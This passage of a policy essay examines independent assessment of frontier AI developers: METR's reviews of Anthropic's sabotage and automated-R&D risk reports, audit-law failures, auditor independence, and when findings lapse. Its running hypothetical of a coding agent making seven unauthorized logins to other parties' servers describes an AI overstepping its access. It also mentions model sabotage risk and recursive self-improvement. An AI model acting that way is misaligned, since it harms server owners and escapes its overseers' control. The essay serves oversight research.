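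*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office said the bill would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. If Congress passed a weak version, developers could face less scrutiny than before.

The bill had not become law by 1 December 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that Trahan was rewriting it and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would override only less strict state laws and would require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

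The new Congress may provide another forum in the meantime. Hendrix and Jackson (2026) explain in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* that the Democrats gain control of both chambers and the power to issue subpoenas on 3 January. Lau and colleagues report that the party's plans include investigating how AI companies disclose safety incidents. A committee could require an assessor or an executive to produce the unredacted report on the coding agent. It cannot fine the developer for the seven logins, but a public hearing would be a consequence in Bovens's informal sense.

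### What Anthropic changed after METR's reviews

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports provide unusually detailed evidence of what happens when an assessor criticises a developer but has no power over it. Anthropic began these reports in October 2025 with a pilot on the risk of sabotage by its own models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise as practice for obligations the company might later have under its own policy.

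METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, addressed whether Claude Opus 4.6 might automate research and so lead to a catastrophe. Anthropic argued that the risk was very low because the model could not yet replace its entry-level researchers. Most of the company's autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

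The key question was whether the model could replace such a researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 1% and one who thought it was 45% would both have chosen it, and an estimate of 45% is hardly evidence of very low risk.

Five employees at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. It also pointed out that following up only on answers that implied more risk could push the result down, though it saw no sign of strong pressure. The survey also didn't cover a model that greatly speeds up research while people still choose its direction, which METR thought could be dangerous too.

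METR wrote an updated review expecting Anthropic to disclose the missing answer and add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements. These corrections would make the report more accurate, but 16 answers on a coarse scale would still not be good evidence. For future surveys, METR recommended more participants, neutral wording and an answer option for probabilities below 1%.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. In March, METR (2026) had also agreed with the overall conclusion of the sabotage report for the same model, though it found several supporting claims weak. It said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without major incidents.

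These were honest judgements, but they show a serious limit of reviewing a model after its release. Some of the reassurance came from the fact that nothing terrible had happened since the release. If the model had been dangerous, that evidence would instead have been harm to people. METR's official work on the research section began on 6 March, when Opus 4.6 was already on sale, so the review could not have influenced the decision to release it.

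In both cases, the changes METR describes were made to a document. Developers have reacted more strongly to concrete faults. For example, CAISI found flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. An engineer can reproduce a software flaw and fix it. If an assessor finds that the case for a release is weak, the developer needs to gather more evidence or delay the release. Either is a much greater burden than a software fix, and the assessor cannot require it under a voluntary arrangement.

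### When a company judges its own threshold

METR's next major report on Anthropic tested this more severely. On 5 November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI was probably responsible for much of the acceleration. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's team had access to internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees.

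The finding matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats "dramatic acceleration" as a threshold. In his newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who had read her colleagues' report and thought Anthropic had apparently already crossed it. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow further progress.

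Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted many of METR's conclusions. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish new safety measures and its own analysis, including where it stands against its policy.

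Anthropic deserves credit for inviting an assessor to study such an awkward question. But the company also decides whether it has crossed the threshold and what happens if it has. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* notes that Anthropic can change the policy at any time. The policy gives Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body within the company's structure, a say over large advances in capability. But according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the trust had not used its power to request an outside review of the August report. METR reviewed two sections of that report anyway, in October and November.

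### A compulsory audit that few employers published

New York City's hiring law shows that requiring audits is not enough on its own. Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias each year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups, and the employer publishes a summary. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation.

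In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues report that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for these summaries and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires for job applicants. An outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law or is exempt, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace a human decision, and each employer judges whether its own tool does so.

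A second study from 2024, *Auditing Work* by Lara Groves and colleagues, drew on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners. It concluded that the law had failed to establish an effective auditing regime, partly because key terms were unclear. Auditors also struggled to obtain the data they needed, because the employer must commission the audit but the tool's vendor may hold the records.

Enforcement was also weak. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that New York City's consumer protection department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied largely on complaints, but job applicants can hardly complain if they do not know that a tool rejected them.

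The law also sets no pass mark. An employer that publishes a poor result has met its duty under Local Law 144, although the result might help somebody sue for discrimination. That risk gives an employer with a poor result a reason to decide that its tool falls outside the law.

AI legislation can avoid some of these mistakes. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses a threshold of more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later training as well as the original run. A regulator can check this threshold more easily than whether a tool "substantially" assists a decision. The coding agent's developer might still fall outside the law if it built its product on another company's model. To cover that case, a law would have to apply to products that can act on other people's systems, whoever trained the model.

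### Credibility without control

Critics call it audit-washing when a company uses a weak or narrow audit to look responsible while avoiding real scrutiny. In *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu warned that badly specified audits can give false assurance. In the coding-agent case, the developer might truthfully advertise that "independent experts reviewed our agent" without mentioning the seven logins.

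One objection to voluntary assessment is that the developer gains credibility as soon as the assessor arrives, whatever the assessor finds, and can end the arrangement if it becomes inconvenient. Lawmakers may also feel less urgency to act once respected outsiders are working inside the companies. Stelling and colleagues found that some developers had weakened their safety commitments over time without clear justification, and concluded that the developers' safety policies work better for internal improvement than for outside accountability.

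Defenders reply that somebody has to learn to do this work before a law can require it. An assessor who has never seen a developer's internal records does not know which ones to demand. Stelling and colleagues also note that once one company adopts a measure, others can no longer dismiss it as impractical. A developer that combined the best practices of all 12 companies would score 54% on their scale, three times the median of 18%.

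Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a broader version of this argument in a reply to Nathan Calvin, which thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces in full. Calvin's criticisms of the company included its withdrawal of its promise to pause unilaterally and a draft federal bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Amodei says that a company at the front of the industry can raise standards for everyone by showing that responsible practices work. He points out that Anthropic supported SB 53 even though this did it some political harm, and that it argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. He defends the change to the pause promise as necessary for flexibility, but accepts that the company could have handled the draft bill better.

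The defenders are right that the pilots build skills. METR now has several years of experience with unreleased models and confidential evidence, and any licensed verifier would need people who have done such work. Their argument about precedents is weaker, because a practice that depends on the developer's consent tends to end up with terms the developer likes. If lawmakers copied today's contracts, they might make broad redaction rights permanent. They should use the pilots as evidence of what access is feasible, but set the publication terms themselves.

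### Choosing and paying the assessor

The best evidence on how to make auditors honest comes from a pollution experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions, and they chose and paid the auditors themselves. Esther Duflo and colleagues changed this system for a randomly selected group of factories, mainly by assigning auditors at random, paying them a fixed fee from a central fund, and having other inspectors repeat some of the measurements.

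*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) reported that auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely record a factory as meeting the pollution limit. The factories also reduced their pollution. Because the experiment made all its changes at once, it does not show how much the source of the auditors' pay mattered on its own. But it does show that auditors can report far more truthfully when the company they inspect no longer chooses and pays them.

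AI developers could pay a levy in proportion to revenue, and an independent body could use the money to assign accredited assessors. Random assignment would be hard at first, because few organisations can assess a leading model and each needs time to learn how a company works. An assessor might reasonably stay with the same developer for a fixed term of three years, provided the developer could neither choose nor dismiss it.

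This model differs from the "competitive marketplace" of verifiers that Fathom, an advocacy group, welcomed in the FRONTIER Act. Competition may attract more assessors and lower the price. But if developers choose their own assessors, assessors can also compete by being lenient, as the auditors in Gujarat apparently did. Licensing helps only if the licensing body checks the quality of the assessors' work.

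### Who assesses the assessors

Brundage and colleagues propose two institutions to provide such checks. An accreditation programme would certify assessors at several levels and in specific fields, so a firm qualified to test network security would not automatically be qualified to judge biological risks. A non-profit "auditor of auditors" would set standards, subject to final government approval, and could withdraw accreditation.

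The second body is modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created in 2002 after the Enron scandal. The board inspects firms that audit public companies, and those companies and securities brokers pay for the board through a compulsory fee. In 2024 its staff reported that in about 46% of the audits inspected the previous year, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The board chooses some audits because they look risky, so the figure overstates the problem across the profession. Even so, a mature profession with licences and standards produces a good deal of inadequate work, and investors would not know this without the inspections.

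For the coding agent, an overseer could choose 100 of the 3,000 test runs and read their network records directly. It could also check whether the assessor dropped a finding between the draft and the published report. The second check matters more because a developer is more likely to pressure an assessor over the wording of a conclusion than over the raw data.

California legislators proposed two lighter arrangements in 2025. As introduced, AB 1405 would have AI auditors enrol with the state and let the public report misconduct. SB 813 would let state-approved private bodies certify AI systems, and certified developers would gain some protection in lawsuits. That protection could persuade developers to take part, but it would also make a lenient certifier more harmful. If a certifier missed the seven logins, the server's owner might find it harder to win compensation.

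Any overseer would also have to recruit from the small group of people who understand this work, many of whom have worked for developers or assessors. The proposal has a similar problem, since several of its authors belong to METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and other bodies that could gain from growing demand for audits. Their expertise is a reason to take the proposal seriously, but legislators should hear from people with no stake in the market before deciding who may enter it.

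### Findings that expire

A developer can also escape scrutiny by waiting for a good assessment to go out of date. If customers receive a new release in April, a clean report on the 1 March release no longer describes what they use, but the developer may still quote it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want deep assessments at intervals, reviews after major changes or incidents, and continuous automated monitoring of the parts that change quickly.

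The coding agent's report could list in advance which events cancel which results:

| Event | What lapses | What restores it |
|---|---|---|
| New model weights | All clean results | New customer tasks, planted tasks and a red-team exercise |
| New tool or wider permissions | Planted-task and red-team results, and the violation rate | New runs that use the tool or permissions |
| Rewritten connection filter | All results with the filter on | The same kinds of test, plus every old attack |
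| Confirmed violation at a customer | The claim that the agent "never" does this | Nothing for that release; a repaired release needs its own assessment |
| Twelve months without a retest | Red-team results, because attackers have new methods | A new exercise |

If the developer updates the agent every two weeks, an eight-week assessment will be four releases out of date when it ends. The assessor could automate the customer tasks and run 300 on every release, keeping the red team for larger changes. The assessor should draw new tasks each time, or the developer may gradually fit the agent to the old ones. With a fingerprint of the whole product, the assessor could detect changes even if the developer didn't announce them.

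A clean finding should lapse when the system changes, but an adverse finding should stand until a retest shows that the fault is gone. Otherwise, the developer could change one line of code and declare the finding about the seven logins out of date. The assessor should keep the current status of both kinds of finding on its own website, where the developer cannot edit it and customers can check it before signing a contract.
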